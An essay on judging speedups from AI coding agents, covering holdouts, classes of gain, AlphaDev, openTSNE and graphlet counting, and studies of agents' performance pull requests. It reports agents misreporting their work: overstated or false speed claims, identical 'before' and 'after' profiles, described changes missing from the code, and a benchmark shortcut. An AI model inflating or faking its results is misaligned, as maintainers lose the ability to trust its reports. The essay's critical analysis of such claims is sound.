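In a follow-up experiment, Luu had an agent combine the two approaches. Ripgrep starts searching as usual while another thread prepares the machine code, and switches to that code when it is ready. If preparation takes 3 seconds and the prepared code is twice as fast, a 60-second search would take 3 + 57/2 = 31.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.9x. A 4-second search would take 3.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.14x, and a 2-second search would gain nothing. Short searches may become slower because the preparation occupies a thread.

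Luu tested this on real searches from one laptop, nearly all run by a coding agent. A few very simple queries became two to four times as fast. On representative queries held out from the tuning, the gain was about 7%, and only for the longer searches where the new mode should apply. If such searches take 60% of search time, a 7% gain on them makes searching about 4% faster overall.

Luu's past searches show why a general benchmark might be a poor guide to this workload. Half of the patterns were at least 55 characters long, far longer than what Luu types by hand. About 94% of them occurred only once, so storing prepared code for reuse would rarely help. One search in a hundred took nearly a minute or more, and the longest took almost two hours. These long searches slow Luu's machine down, and they are also the ones where a few seconds of preparation can save more time than it takes.

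Separately, Luu had an agent tune FRE's ordinary mode to these queries and tested the result on queries from a later period. The tuned version was 2% faster than standard ripgrep, and the agent was still improving it. A 2% gain could be timing noise, since Luu doesn't report the number of runs. But FRE had been far behind on general regex tests, and it caught up on the workload Luu cared about once the agent had data from it.

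### Checking where a gain applies

An engineer can find out which workloads gain before publishing a speedup or accepting someone else's:

1. Divide the workloads into groups before tuning starts, and report the number of workloads, the raw times and the speedup for each group.
2. Keep a holdout that the agent can't read, and tell the agent that it exists.
3. Transform some inputs in ways that shouldn't change the running time, and time both versions again.
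4. List every workload that became slower, and by how much.

The groups should reflect differences between users and properties that could affect speed, such as size or structure. For VieCut, cut size and number of nodes would both have been good choices. Choosing the groups in advance matters because if the results are divided in enough ways, some group will show a large gain by chance.

The choice of holdout determines what it tests. VieCut's 33 generated networks come in 11 families of three, and its 20 real-world ones are four versions each of five networks. Setting aside one network from each family and one version of each real network would leave 37 for tuning and 16 for the holdout. This would test whether the thresholds suit new networks of familiar kinds. Setting aside whole families would be a harder test, because it would check whether the gains carry over to kinds of network the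 agent has never seen. The ripgrep benchmarks were something like this harder test for FRE, because they measure a different kind of use from rebar.

A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse. If an engineer checks ten versions on it and keeps the best, the holdout has become part of the tuning. One solution is to save a second holdout for a single final test. Another, which Böhme recommends, is the reusable holdout that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. In its simplest form, a program compares each version's score on the tuning workloads with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only the tuning score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a set amount, it reports the holdout score with random noise added.

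Transforming the inputs can expose unwritten assumptions. Multiplying every weight in a network by a million leaves the minimum cut in the same place, so it should hardly affect the running time. But it would have turned a cut of 89 into one of 89 million, and the queue in the old VieCut would then have needed roughly 100 gigabytes. A user could trigger this just by changing the unit of the weights. Renumbering the nodes at random is another useful test, but it can slow any program down by scattering related data across memory, so it is better to compare the speedup before and after the transformation than the running time alone.

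Sometimes changing the input should change the running time by a known amount. For most searches, for example, doubling the length of the text should roughly double the time. The FRE shortcut that returned "one" without reading the text would have taken the same time on a text twice as long.

Finding out what a code change slowed down requires many workloads. *FormulaCode*, a benchmark by Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026), makes this practical for scientific Python software. It contains 957 performance problems, each with an average of about 265 community-maintained timing tests. At the 5% significance level, noise alone would make about 13 of those 265 tests appear faster or slower, with about half appearing slower, so an engineer should time apparent slowdowns again before rejecting a code change.

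Böhme goes further, suggesting that developers look for the inputs on which a new method stops doing well. This would produce a "map of effectiveness" showing which method is best under which conditions, instead of one overall ranking. Böhme describes a study of tools that test programs with random inputs, in which the best tool depended on the size of the programs. LibFuzzer would have beaten all the others if the benchmark had contained smaller programs. For a speedup, an engineer can draw such a map by varying one property at a time until the new version is no faster than the old. In the ripgrep example with 3 seconds of preparation, this happens when a search lasts 3 seconds.

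### Tuning to one workload on purpose

Fitting a program closely to one workload can be worthwhile. A company that runs the same kind of query a billion times a day has good reason to make that query fast, even if others become slower. When Luu worked on Bing's search index, it contained several specialised compilers because one engineer had wanted the best possible speed in each place. Few companies could afford such work. Now that agents have made it much cheaper, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, expects software fitted to individual workloads to become common. Michael Malis, who started the database project pgrust, has suggested looking at what individual customers run and adding optimisations for them.

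Whether a workload-specific speedup counts as overfitting depends on how broadly someone claims it applies, because the same change can justify a narrow claim but not a broad one. "2% faster on my searches" accurately described what Luu measured, whereas "the world's fastest regex engine" would have been false. Bader and colleagues suggest that VieCut users retune its thresholds on their own networks, which makes sense for anyone who regularly works with similar networks.

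A tuned program's speedup also depends on future inputs resembling past ones. To test this, the best holdout is a set of inputs that arrived after the tuning data, as in Luu's test, because a random sample from the same month would miss any change over time. But even a later holdout can't show the effect of changes that haven't happened yet. Luu's searches come mostly from a coding agent, for example, and a new model could write quite different patterns.

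Suppose tuning makes the usual inputs run 1.2 times as fast but makes unfamiliar inputs take five times as long. If unfamiliar inputs took up a share w of the old running time, the new running time is (1 − w)/1.2 + 5w times the old one. The gain disappears when w reaches 4%. At 10%, the whole workload takes 25% longer than before the tuning.

A fallback limits this loss. The new VieCut tries two ways of sharing work and keeps the faster one, so it needs no advance information about the kind of network. The modified ripgrep runs its ordinary search until the faster code is ready. Where neither approach is possible, a team can keep the general version installed, time both versions on a small sample of real inputs, and switch back when the tuned version is no longer faster.

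## Deciding whether a gain is new or was overlooked

An engineer who knows how large a speedup is and which workloads get it does not yet know whether the agent discovered a new method or removed waste that anybody could have removed. Waste in one neglected program suggests similar waste in others. A new method can speed up every program that does the same task, but nobody can predict when the next one will come.

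Anyone who claims that an optimisation is new should also say what it is new to. Almost any optimisation is new to the program being optimised, but it may already be known in a neighbouring field or used in a rival program that the maintainers have never tried.

### Five classes of gain

| Class | Evidence that a change belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm or mathematical step | A thorough search, with a specialist's help, turns up no earlier version | Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications |
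| Known idea not yet applied here | An older paper or a rival program contains the idea | Connections between distant layers in NanoGPT |
| Routine engineering nobody had done | A profile points to the waste, and a standard remedy works without special knowledge of the task | Smaller link records in VieCut |
| Removal of an assumption that no longer holds | Old comments, code changes or test data show why the assumption made sense, and current workloads break it | VieCut's queue, which suited small cuts |
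| Trade of memory, accuracy or generality for speed | The new version needs more memory, gives less exact answers or handles fewer inputs | Liquid's stored text for the numbers 0 to 999 |

The matrix example is unusually clear because anyone can count the multiplications. Strassen's seven-multiplication method, applied twice to 4 by 4 matrices, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent of that name that found a method using 48, improving on the best previously known for complex numbers. The NanoGPT connections were also a real improvement, but Cunningham and Shetty point out that the pattern came from computer vision, where researchers had used it since 2015.

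A change that gains speed by using more memory, increasing error or accepting a narrower range of inputs is a trade. Trades need a separate class because the original developers may have seen the same gain and rejected it. Measuring memory use, error and the range of accepted inputs before and after the change can identify a trade.

One agent run usually produces changes of several classes, so it is better to classify each change than the run as a whole.

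### Three speedups by one agent

In September 2026, Poličar and colleagues reported on three pieces of scientific software they had given to Claude Opus 5. People set the scope of each job and the rules for a correct result. The agent then worked alone, and people who maintain such software reviewed what it wrote.

One of the programs was openTSNE, which its developers had already optimised heavily. It has two methods for drawing its maps without comparing every pair of data points, and after a night's work the agent had made both of them faster. These are the times for 500,000 data points:

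| Method | Threads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes–Hut | 1 | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Barnes–Hut | 8 | 12 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| FIt-SNE | 1 | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| FIt-SNE | 8 | 140 seconds | 28 seconds |

The speedups ranged from 4.4x to 7.7x. If all 34 changes the agent kept had contributed equally to the 7.7x speedup, each would have made the program about 6% faster, since 1.062³⁴ is roughly 7.7. Most of the changes that Poličar and colleagues describe are routine engineering, such as improving the memory layout, doing more work in parallel and writing separate code for special cases.

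In one mathematical change, the agent simplified a formula in a stage of FIt-SNE, which cut that stage's time by about a quarter. Even if that stage had taken all of the running time, the program would have become only about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). FIt-SNE became 5x faster on eight threads, so the other changes must have contributed at least about 3.75x.

Another job was single-sample gene set enrichment analysis (ssGSEA), which biologists use to estimate how active a group of genes is in one sample. The method ranks the sample's genes by activity and goes down the list, keeping a running total that rises at each gene in the group. It then adds up the totals from every position and subtracts a similar sum for the genes outside the group.

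The fastest existing package, GSEApy, unnecessarily goes through the whole list of genes for every group. In a list of ten genes, a gene at position 3 raises the running total at positions 3 to 10, so it counts eight times, which a program can calculate from the gene's position alone. The sum for the other genes follows from the remaining positions. If a sample has 20,000 genes and the group has 100, a program can do about 100 steps instead of 20,000.

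Another package, GSVA, already used a formula of this kind, but its code didn't benefit from it. The agent rewrote the formula as a multiplication of matrices that are mostly zeros, which standard tools do quickly. Scoring 2,000 groups in 1,000 samples took 5 minutes with GSEApy and 2.2 seconds with the agent's version, which is 136x faster and gives the same scores.

This gain combines a known idea that nobody had applied properly with some routine engineering. It is also asymptotic, because the work per group now depends on the group's size instead of the number of genes. So an asymptotic gain doesn't have to come from a new algorithm, although people often assume it does.

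The last job was the pattern-counting program. Graphlets are small connected patterns in a network, and a node can play different roles in them, called orbits. A node at the end of a path, for example, is in a different orbit from one in the middle. Patterns of up to five nodes have 73 orbits, and the program counts how often each node occupies each of them. Orca, from 2014, counts the easier patterns directly and calculates the rest from equations that relate the counts.

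On a network of human proteins with about 22,000 nodes and 340,000 links, the agent's program took 13 seconds and Orca took 35 minutes, about 160 times as long. Listing every pattern would have taken an estimated three and a half days. Poličar and colleagues call the result "an entirely new algorithm", but they do not describe how it works, and they compared it only with Orca and with listing every pattern. The claim is plausible because one of the team helped develop Orca, but it still needs to be checked against other people's work since 2014.

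### Search papers and rival programs

A literature search should come before any other test of novelty, because a single older publication can rule out novelty. In this case, the search finds *Efficiently Counting Vertex Orbits of All 5-vertex Subgraphs, by EVOKE* (Pashanasangi and Seshadhri, 2019). It describes EVOKE, a program intended to do the same job as Orca, which is to count all 73 orbits exactly for every node.

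EVOKE cuts patterns into smaller pieces. For example, to count the four-link paths centred on a node, it counts the two-link paths that end at the node, calculates how many pairs they can form, and subtracts the pairs that overlap. With 1,000 two-link paths, this takes one multiplication and a correction instead of listing about 500,000 pairs. The full method has more than 50 such equations.

Pashanasangi and Seshadhri timed both programs on real networks. These four show the range:

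| Network | Links | Orca | EVOKE | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors of computer science papers | 1.5 million | 171,320 s | 26,910 s | 6.4x |
| Social network (Brightkite) | 213,000 | 563 s | 7.7 s | 73x |
| Web pages (Google) | 4.3 million | 76,370 s | 105 s | 728x |
| Email | 364,000 | 17,360 s | 13.2 s | 1,317x |

On the eight networks that Orca could finish, another program's geometric mean speedup over Orca works out at about 94x, even though Orca ran on the more powerful machine for networks with over a million links. A speedup of 160x over Orca is therefore well within what that program had reached seven years earlier.

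Poličar and colleagues don't time or cite EVOKE. They report speedups of up to two orders of magnitude "over the fastest existing tools", but they haven't established that for graphlets. Orca was a weak baseline for this claim, although it is a fair one for somebody who uses Orca today.

The agent's algorithm may still be new. Pashanasangi and Seshadhri prove that EVOKE's running time grows no faster than the number of certain small pieces in the network, which include paths of three links. Doubling the links in a random network without adding nodes gives each node about twice as many neighbours, so the number of three-link paths rises about eightfold. The agent's program took only about four times as long with each doubling. If that pattern continued on larger networks, the program's running time would grow more slowly than the limit proved for EVOKE.

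A few timings can't establish this, though, because a program may spend most of its time on work that grows slowly, which can hide a faster-growing part until the networks get larger. The timings in the two papers don't establish it either, because they come from different computers and different networks. EVOKE took 13 seconds on an email network with roughly as many links as the protein network but twelve times as many nodes, so the email network's links are much more thinly spread.

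Nobody has yet shown whether the graphlet program uses a new algorithm or a known idea that hadn't yet been applied. The program and EVOKE are both public, so somebody could time them on the same laptop and have a specialist compare their methods. Even a close match wouldn't show that the agent copied EVOKE's method, but EVOKE's code has been public for years and could well have been in the model's training data.

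Poličar and colleagues write about "graphlet counting", while Pashanasangi and Seshadhri mostly write about "vertex orbit counts", so a search for one phrase could miss the other. Searching for several descriptions of the task and looking through later papers that cite the program being replaced is safer. EVOKE's developers compare it with Orca throughout, so their paper would turn up among the papers citing Orca. If the search finds nothing, a record of where and how somebody looked lets readers judge how far to trust the claim that "we found no earlier version".

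### Remove changes one at a time

When a new version contains several changes, the most impressive one may not be the one that made it faster. Removing one change at a time and timing the result shows how much each one matters.

AlphaDev's sorting routines are a good example. AlphaDev, which was not a language model, learned by trial and error to build programs one processor instruction at a time, with a reward for correct and fast ones. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that it found ways to sort three and five numbers with fewer instructions than the best human versions. Developers added its routines to a standard library for C++, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade.

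The gains were large on short lists and tiny on long ones. With 32-bit whole numbers on an Intel processor, the new code cut the time to sort five numbers by 71%, but the time to sort 262,144 numbers by only 1%. For the long list, the cut was 1.7% on an ARM processor, and Mankowitz and colleagues detected no difference on an AMD one. With decimal numbers, sorting the long list took 1.2% longer on the Intel processor. A long sort calls the short routines many times but spends most of its time on other work.

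Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to branchless code and a new trick they call the swap move. A processor normally predicts the result of each comparison and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Branchless code avoids this delay by running the same instructions whatever the numbers are. The swap move uses what earlier steps have established. For example, if a program needs the smallest of A, B and C, and an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, it only needs to find the smaller of A and B, which saves one instruction.

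Later timings help to separate the two. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, compared many ways of sorting three numbers:

| Version | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Standard library's general sort | 29.0 |
| Simple handwritten code with branches | 27.7 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 |
| Simple handwritten code that the compiler made branchless | 6.6 |
| Best version from Ullrich and Hack's own search | 5.8 |

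Removing the branches made the handwritten code 4.2 times as fast. AlphaDev's version, which saves an instruction, was no faster than the branchless handwritten code. Programmers already knew about branchless sorting, and Mankowitz and colleagues used it as their human baseline. Most of the gain on short lists therefore probably came from a known idea that the library had not yet applied. The swap move may well be new, but it contributed much less.

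The claim that nobody could do better was also too broad. Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Neri (2023) disproved this in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* with a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that looks up the answer in a small table. AlphaDev could not use loops or lookup tables. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed that 17 is the minimum for the kind of program AlphaDev was building, counting the six instructions that load and store the numbers.

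Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri didn't claim it was original, because somebody had very likely written the same code before. But in Ullrich and Hack's test, AlphaDev's version was slightly faster than Neri's. Differences this small seem to depend mostly on the machine and compiler.

Removing changes one at a time to measure their effects can mislead when two of them fix the same waste. Suppose one change stores a result for reuse and another avoids asking for it twice. Removing either one may not slow the program, because the other still prevents the repeated work, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing related changes together as well as separately shows their combined effect.

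It also helps to check whether tuning the settings of an earlier version would have produced the same gain. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and automatically tuned the numbers in them, with only 24 trials each, without changing their structure. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run, so in those cases the model's later changes had gained no more than ordinary tuning would have. The programs were meant to score highly rather than run fast, but the same check works on any optimisation with adjustable numbers.

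### Ask a specialist what the gain would have cost

A specialist can often tell whether a change is routine even when no paper describes it. The most useful question to ask one is how many days a competent person would have needed to find the change, because the answer shows who the gain was easy for.

In its best-known speedup, AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster by finding better ways to divide large multiplications into smaller ones. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of it. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, and now takes days of automated experiments. The speedup is therefore probably routine engineering that used to need a lot of expert time. AlphaEvolve also found the 48-step matrix multiplication, so a tool's best discovery doesn't show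 whether its other results are new.

Specialists gave a more detailed verdict on a kernel in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). The paper presents TTT-Discover, a method that continues to train a language model while the model searches for a solution. The researchers tried it on a past contest to speed up TriMul, an operation used by the protein-structure program AlphaFold. On an NVIDIA H100, the new kernel took 1,161 microseconds, making it 1.18 times as fast as the best human entry, which took 1,371.

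Three organisers of the contest reviewed the kernel and judged its strategy "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". Most of the running time went on moving data to and from memory between many small operations. The best human entries had joined some of these operations together, which is routine engineering, and the new kernel joined more of them. For the large matrix multiplications, it made another routine choice and used NVIDIA's own library, which is hard to beat.

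The organisers also noticed that the kernel trades precision for speed by storing intermediate values in 16 bits. The contest's rules allowed this, but it could make calculations unstable in a full program. To find out how much of the 1.18x speedup came from this change, an engineer could restore the original precision and time the kernel again.

An estimate is more useful if the specialist makes it before seeing the answer. A reviewer can show the specialist the old code and its profile, say that a speedup exists, and ask where it is and how long it would take to find. If the specialist names the right place within an hour, the gain was easy to find, at least for a specialist who knows it exists. Poličar and colleagues had the developers of openTSNE and Orca check the agent's work for correctness. Those developers would also have been good people to ask for an estimate, but only before they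 had read the new code.

### Give the task to someone who hasn't seen the answer

Trying to find the gain again is more reliable than estimating how hard it was to find. A reviewer can give the old program, the same benchmark and the same budget to an engineer from outside the project, or to an older model. The model's training should have ended before the improvement was published, since a newer model may reproduce it from its training data. If the older model succeeds, the gain could have been found at least since that model became available, and people had overlooked it.

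An older model's failure to find an idea is weaker evidence than a success. A model that finds the idea in a quarter of its attempts will still miss it ten times in a row about 6% of the time. It may also fail for unrelated reasons, such as poor tools for running the benchmark.

Whether an older method can find the same gain also depends on where its search starts. Mankowitz and colleagues gave AlphaDev's task to an established random search method, which they had adapted to sorting. It couldn't find the shortest routines from an empty program. When they started it from a good human solution, it matched AlphaDev on sorting three, four and five numbers and used less computing. An older method could therefore reach these improvements from existing human code.

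On an ordinary computer, Ullrich and Hack's search, which also used older techniques, took about 0.1 seconds to find a routine for sorting three numbers. AlphaDev took six minutes on Google's specialised chips. For five numbers, their search took 11 minutes and AlphaDev took about 17 hours. But Ullrich and Hack designed their search after AlphaDev had shown that shorter routines existed and roughly how long they were, so their search times understate how hard the discovery was in 2023.

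A rerun can also show how much an agent's success depended on luck. Pelleriti and colleagues picked 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. Much of a typical breakthrough was therefore repeatable, at least for a model given the same information.

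On TriMul, other searchers have since passed TTT-Discover. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) gives times of 1,129 and 1,131 microseconds for kernels from two other AI methods, and 1,128 for the leading eligible public entry. All three are about 3% faster than TTT-Discover's kernel and within 0.3% of each other. Three such similar results suggest that the gain did not require a rare insight, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that TTT-Discover's code was public and later searchers could have learned from it.

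### See whether the idea works elsewhere

A real idea about a task usually helps on more than the benchmark where it was found. The TriMul kernel meets this standard. The researchers tuned it only on the H100, but it was also faster than the best human entries on three other GPU models, and on the older A100 it took less than half as long. The kernel joins operations to save memory traffic, which helps on almost any GPU.

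The search method itself did less well in a second contest, on a part of DeepSeek's language models, where TTT-Discover produced no kernel significantly faster than the best human entry. How well an idea works on other problems and how well the agent does on them need separate tests.

AlphaDev's routines can be used in larger sorts, but most of the benefit disappears. On their own, they sorted three numbers 4.3 times as fast as the standard library in Ullrich and Hack's test. Inside a complete sorting program, they reduced the total time by about 3%. The programmer Justine Tunney removed such routines from a sorting function, and its speed rose from 255 to 275 megabytes a second (Justine, 2023, *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*). The swap move itself is more general than these results suggest, since the same situation occurs in sorting routines of many sizes.

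This test can't establish novelty, because well-known ideas carry over best. It is most useful for exposing a setting that suits only one benchmark, or a trade-off that other users could not accept. For the graphlet program, the natural next step would be to count orbits in networks with tens of millions of links. EVOKE can already do this within about an hour for several such networks.

### Why found ideas look obvious

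Once someone has pointed out an improvement, it is hard to imagine not seeing it. The instruction AlphaDev removed copies one register to another, and Justine shows that the code gives the right answer with or without it. Anyone can now delete that line and confirm this in a minute. Before 2023, a programmer would first have had to suspect that one of 18 apparently necessary instructions could be removed.

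In hindsight, reviewers underrate gains because they see the change that worked without the many that failed, and because they already know which part of the program to look at. The 20 or so improvements that Karpathy's agent found each look trivial, but the agent needed about 700 attempts to find which settings to adjust. The length of the final change is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

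One way to correct for this is to mix the successes with the failures. The openTSNE agent kept 34 of about 60 ideas. A reviewer could give a specialist descriptions of all 60, without the results, and ask for the 34 most likely to work. Choosing at random would get about 19 right (34 × 34/60). A score of 30 would mean that most of the good ideas were predictable, while a score near 19 would mean that they only look obvious afterwards. The test takes little work if the agent has kept a log of its failures.

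Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and take a standard technique for a brilliant one, especially when they don't know the field and the speedup is large. This mistake is easier to correct, because one older paper describing the technique is enough. It is also common with agents, because a model trained on most of the published literature can apply an idea from a field that neither its user nor the program's maintainers have heard of.

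## Deciding whether to accept the change

A maintainer may believe every number in a submission and still refuse the change. Whoever finds an optimisation does the work once, but maintainers have to read the new code, keep it working and explain it to newcomers for as long as it stays in the program. A real gain can also be useless. Two of the changes the NanoGPT maintainer turned down relied on the contest's exact accuracy target, which nobody outside the contest shares.

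### What faster code costs to keep

Faster code is often longer, because it treats some inputs separately. VieCut now has two kinds of queue and a rule for choosing between them, so anybody who changes one has to check the other. The extra paths also make faults harder to find. A program that stores results for reuse can return an outdated one, and the wrong answer may appear far from the code that caused it. A mistake in how threads share data may appear in one run out of a thousand.

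Code written for one type of processor adds a different kind of work. Intel and ARM chips, for example, have different versions of the instructions the expert used in Pillow, so a project that supports both needs two versions of the code and a machine of each type for testing.

Optimisations also go out of date, as the Firefox clean-up and VieCut's old queue did. A maintainer who accepts a threshold tuned to current inputs takes on the job of noticing when it needs retuning.

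A change also takes up reviewers' time, which is scarcer now that an agent can produce more code overnight than a small team can read in a week. A change that deletes a line, as the Firefox fix did, brings almost none of these burdens, so a maintainer can reasonably accept it for a gain too small to justify new code.

### A 2% gain for 400 new lines

Go back to the program that uses $100,000 of computing a year, and suppose that saving 2% of it now takes 400 new lines. Reading them takes four hours, or $400 at $100 an hour. The yearly figures, all invented, might look like this:

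| Item | Per year |
|---|---|
| Computing saved | +$2,000 |
| Ten hours of upkeep | −$1,000 |
| A 5% chance of a fault costing $10,000 | −$500 |
| Net gain | +$500 |

The change pays for its review in about ten months and is worth $2,100 over five years, though it first appeared to be worth $2,000 a year. If the computing bill were below $75,000, upkeep and faults would cost more than the change saved, even if the review were free.

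The margin also depends on how precise the 2% estimate is. With a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 3.5%, the yearly result could range from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $2,000. More timing runs are cheap compared with several years of upkeep, so the maintainer should ask for them before deciding.

Asking for a smaller version may help even more, because a few lines often produce most of the gain. If 30 of the 400 lines give 1.5%, and the costs of upkeep and faults shrink in proportion to the code, the short version saves $1,500 a year and costs about $110. After costs, it is worth nearly three times as much per year as the full version.

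Agents may also reduce the cost of upkeep. If an agent did enough of that work to cut the ten hours to two and a half, the full version would net $1,250 a year instead of $500. I would not count on the cost of faults falling as quickly, because a person still has to notice that an answer is wrong.

In open-source software, the people who maintain a change are usually not the ones who save money from it. If 1,000 companies each save $2,000 a year, the change is worth $2 million a year to them, but a volunteer may spend ten hours a year maintaining it. On those figures, the change is worth accepting, and the volunteer has a good argument for asking one of the companies to help maintain it.

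### How often projects accept agents' optimisations

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. The maintainers can discuss it, then merge it into the program or close it. For *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), Peng, Calvo and colleagues collected 1,130 performance pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and June 2026. They matched these by week with 1,130 others that showed no sign of AI involvement, drawn from the same pool of projects.

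| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Median lines changed | 130.5 | 81 |
| Gave some support for the performance claim | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Main support was a benchmark, among those that gave any | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Main support was reasoning about the code, among those that gave any | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Included a performance figure, among those that gave any support | 50.9% | 52.4% |

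Agents and people attempted similar kinds of optimisation, so the 19-point difference in their merge rates doesn't come from agents trying more unusual ones. In both groups, about a third of the changes concerned how programs store and access data in memory, and about a fifth changed an algorithm.

Reasoning about the code can be enough to accept a change. If a program runs the same database query twice, a reviewer doesn't need a benchmark to know that running it once is less work. People seem to adjust their evidence to the change, since they gave evidence for 73.5% of simple clean-ups and 82.8% of other optimisations. Agents gave evidence about equally often for both (83.0% and 81.7%), which suggests that they were following a habit more than judging what a reviewer would doubt.

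Both groups often leave out measurements. Multiplying the rates together shows that only about 42% of all pull requests gave any performance figure, whether an agent or a person opened them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Peng and colleagues searched the text automatically and would have missed numbers in screenshots. It could also be lower, because in a sample they checked, about one in eight of the pull requests the search picked out contained no real performance result.

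Agents' evidence improved over the period. By the end, they used benchmarks about as often as people did, and more than 90% of pull requests in both groups included some kind of evidence. The averages in the table therefore probably understate how well current agents support their claims.

### What happened when researchers ran the changes

The lower merge rate would be reassuring if maintainers were rejecting the changes that didn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* tests this by running some of the proposed changes. It covers 1,262 performance fixes that six agents proposed to 582 projects up to October 2025. By then, people had merged 625, and 480 had closed without a merge. The fixes come from a public collection of agents' pull requests that Peng and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not independent.

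The researchers selected 30 merged fixes that included test changes and that they could build and time on their own. They ran the old and new versions alternately, 12 times each, at three input sizes. A fix passed if, on the largest inputs, the new version was at least 5% faster, the difference was statistically significant, and any number in the claim was close to the measured result.

Eighteen of the 30 passed. Three made the program faster, but by less than the agent had claimed, and nine made it slower or showed no significant gain. Fourteen of the 30 also gave different results from the old code on inputs that the projects' tests didn't cover. Some of those inputs may never occur in practice, but an optimisation isn't supposed to change any results.

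Merging a fix didn't establish that it worked, but these numbers don't give a failure rate for merged fixes in general, because the researchers chose fixes that were practical to run. A real 2% improvement would also fail the 5% threshold.

Rejection was no more reliable as a sign that a fix had failed. The researchers also ran 23 rejected fixes whose agents had reported a measurement. They used a looser rule, so a claim of 3x held if they measured at least 2x. Six claims held, four held in part and 13 didn't hold. This was a pilot with three runs per version, mostly on inputs an agent had made up, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. But at least a few maintainers probably rejected a real speedup.

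Few of the discussions show anyone checking whether the change made the software faster. Nobody gave a reason in 61% of the 480 rejections, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 13. The agent Devin closed 37 of its own proposed changes after a week without activity. Many people merged the work of an agent they were running themselves. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, nearly all without a written comment. One owner took four minutes to merge a fix to wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves. The fix was meant to store the sound's frequencies for reuse, but it never saved the copy it was supposed to compare new data with, so the program still recalculated the frequencies every time.

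Whether a project accepted a fix depended more on its history with agents than on the fix itself. Acceptance rose from about a third for agents with the weakest record in a project to 70% for those with the strongest. Fixes with tests were accepted no more often than those without. Trusting a proven contributor is a sensible way to save time, and a good record may partly reflect good work, but it can't replace measuring the speed of the change itself.

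The share of deleted lines in a fix made some difference to whether it was merged. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within the same project. This makes sense, since a fix that replaces old code leaves less to maintain than one that adds a new layer beside it.

### The questions that exposed bad claims

A reviewer could settle a case quickly by asking for evidence. Copilot proposed storing some frequently used data in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, with changes to eight other files. A reviewer asked what the change would save in practice, and Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The reviewer then asked whether anybody had evidence that this code took much time, and the pull request closed four hours after it had opened. Profiling the code first would have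 shown how much time it took before anybody had to review the change.

Several other claims would have failed a simple check:

- In an add-on for the 3D program Blender, an agent's "before" and "after" profiles came from the same version of the code. The change made one benchmark 57 times slower.
- An agent claimed a 2x to 7x speedup for a function in the build tool rsbuild. On 1,000 inputs, the new version took two and a half times as long as the old one.
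- One description promised to split a web program into smaller pieces, but the code didn't contain that change, and the two builds were identical.
- A change to the scheduling program cal.com made it 25% slower, and for one time zone it returned half the available slots.
- A faster version of browser-use, which lets agents operate web pages, found only 1,334 of the 2,000 buttons and other controls on a test page.

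A performance test is useful only if it fails on the old code. In several of the rejected fixes, the new tests also passed on the old version, so they would still pass if somebody later undid the optimisation. The time limit also matters. In another cal.com fix, Devin reported that a function had gone from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a test that allowed 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested 1 second. Either limit would catch a return to the old code, but the function could become 14 times slower and still pass even the stricter test.

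### Google's overnight run on its Agent Development Kit

A team at Google gave an agent much more guidance about what its reviewers wanted. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes two runs on the Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents. ADK has about 205,000 lines of code and 16,892 unit tests. The team asked the model to make ADK add "no noticeable overhead" without changing its public interface or what it sends to a language model.

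The first run took two hours. The agent spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited anything, and it found waste in how ADK copied conversations and loaded packages. But it slightly altered a public data format, ran only 216 of the tests and left its benchmark results out of the pull request.

For the second run, the team added its written review guidelines to the project and asked the agent for before-and-after figures. The agent worked for 11 hours without supervision. It first timed four workloads, including a 200-step conversation and an application with 20 cooperating agents. Three minutes before it finished, it was still fixing a fault in a cache it had written. It then reran the whole test suite. It proposed six optimisations across 32 files.

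The maintainers shipped two of the proposals and rejected four, so following the guidelines and running every test was not enough to get most of them through review. The cache doesn't match either of the shipped changes, so it probably belonged to one of the rejected ones. The two shipped changes dealt with the same waste that the two-hour run had found, so the extra nine hours probably did more to make those changes acceptable than to find further speed worth having.

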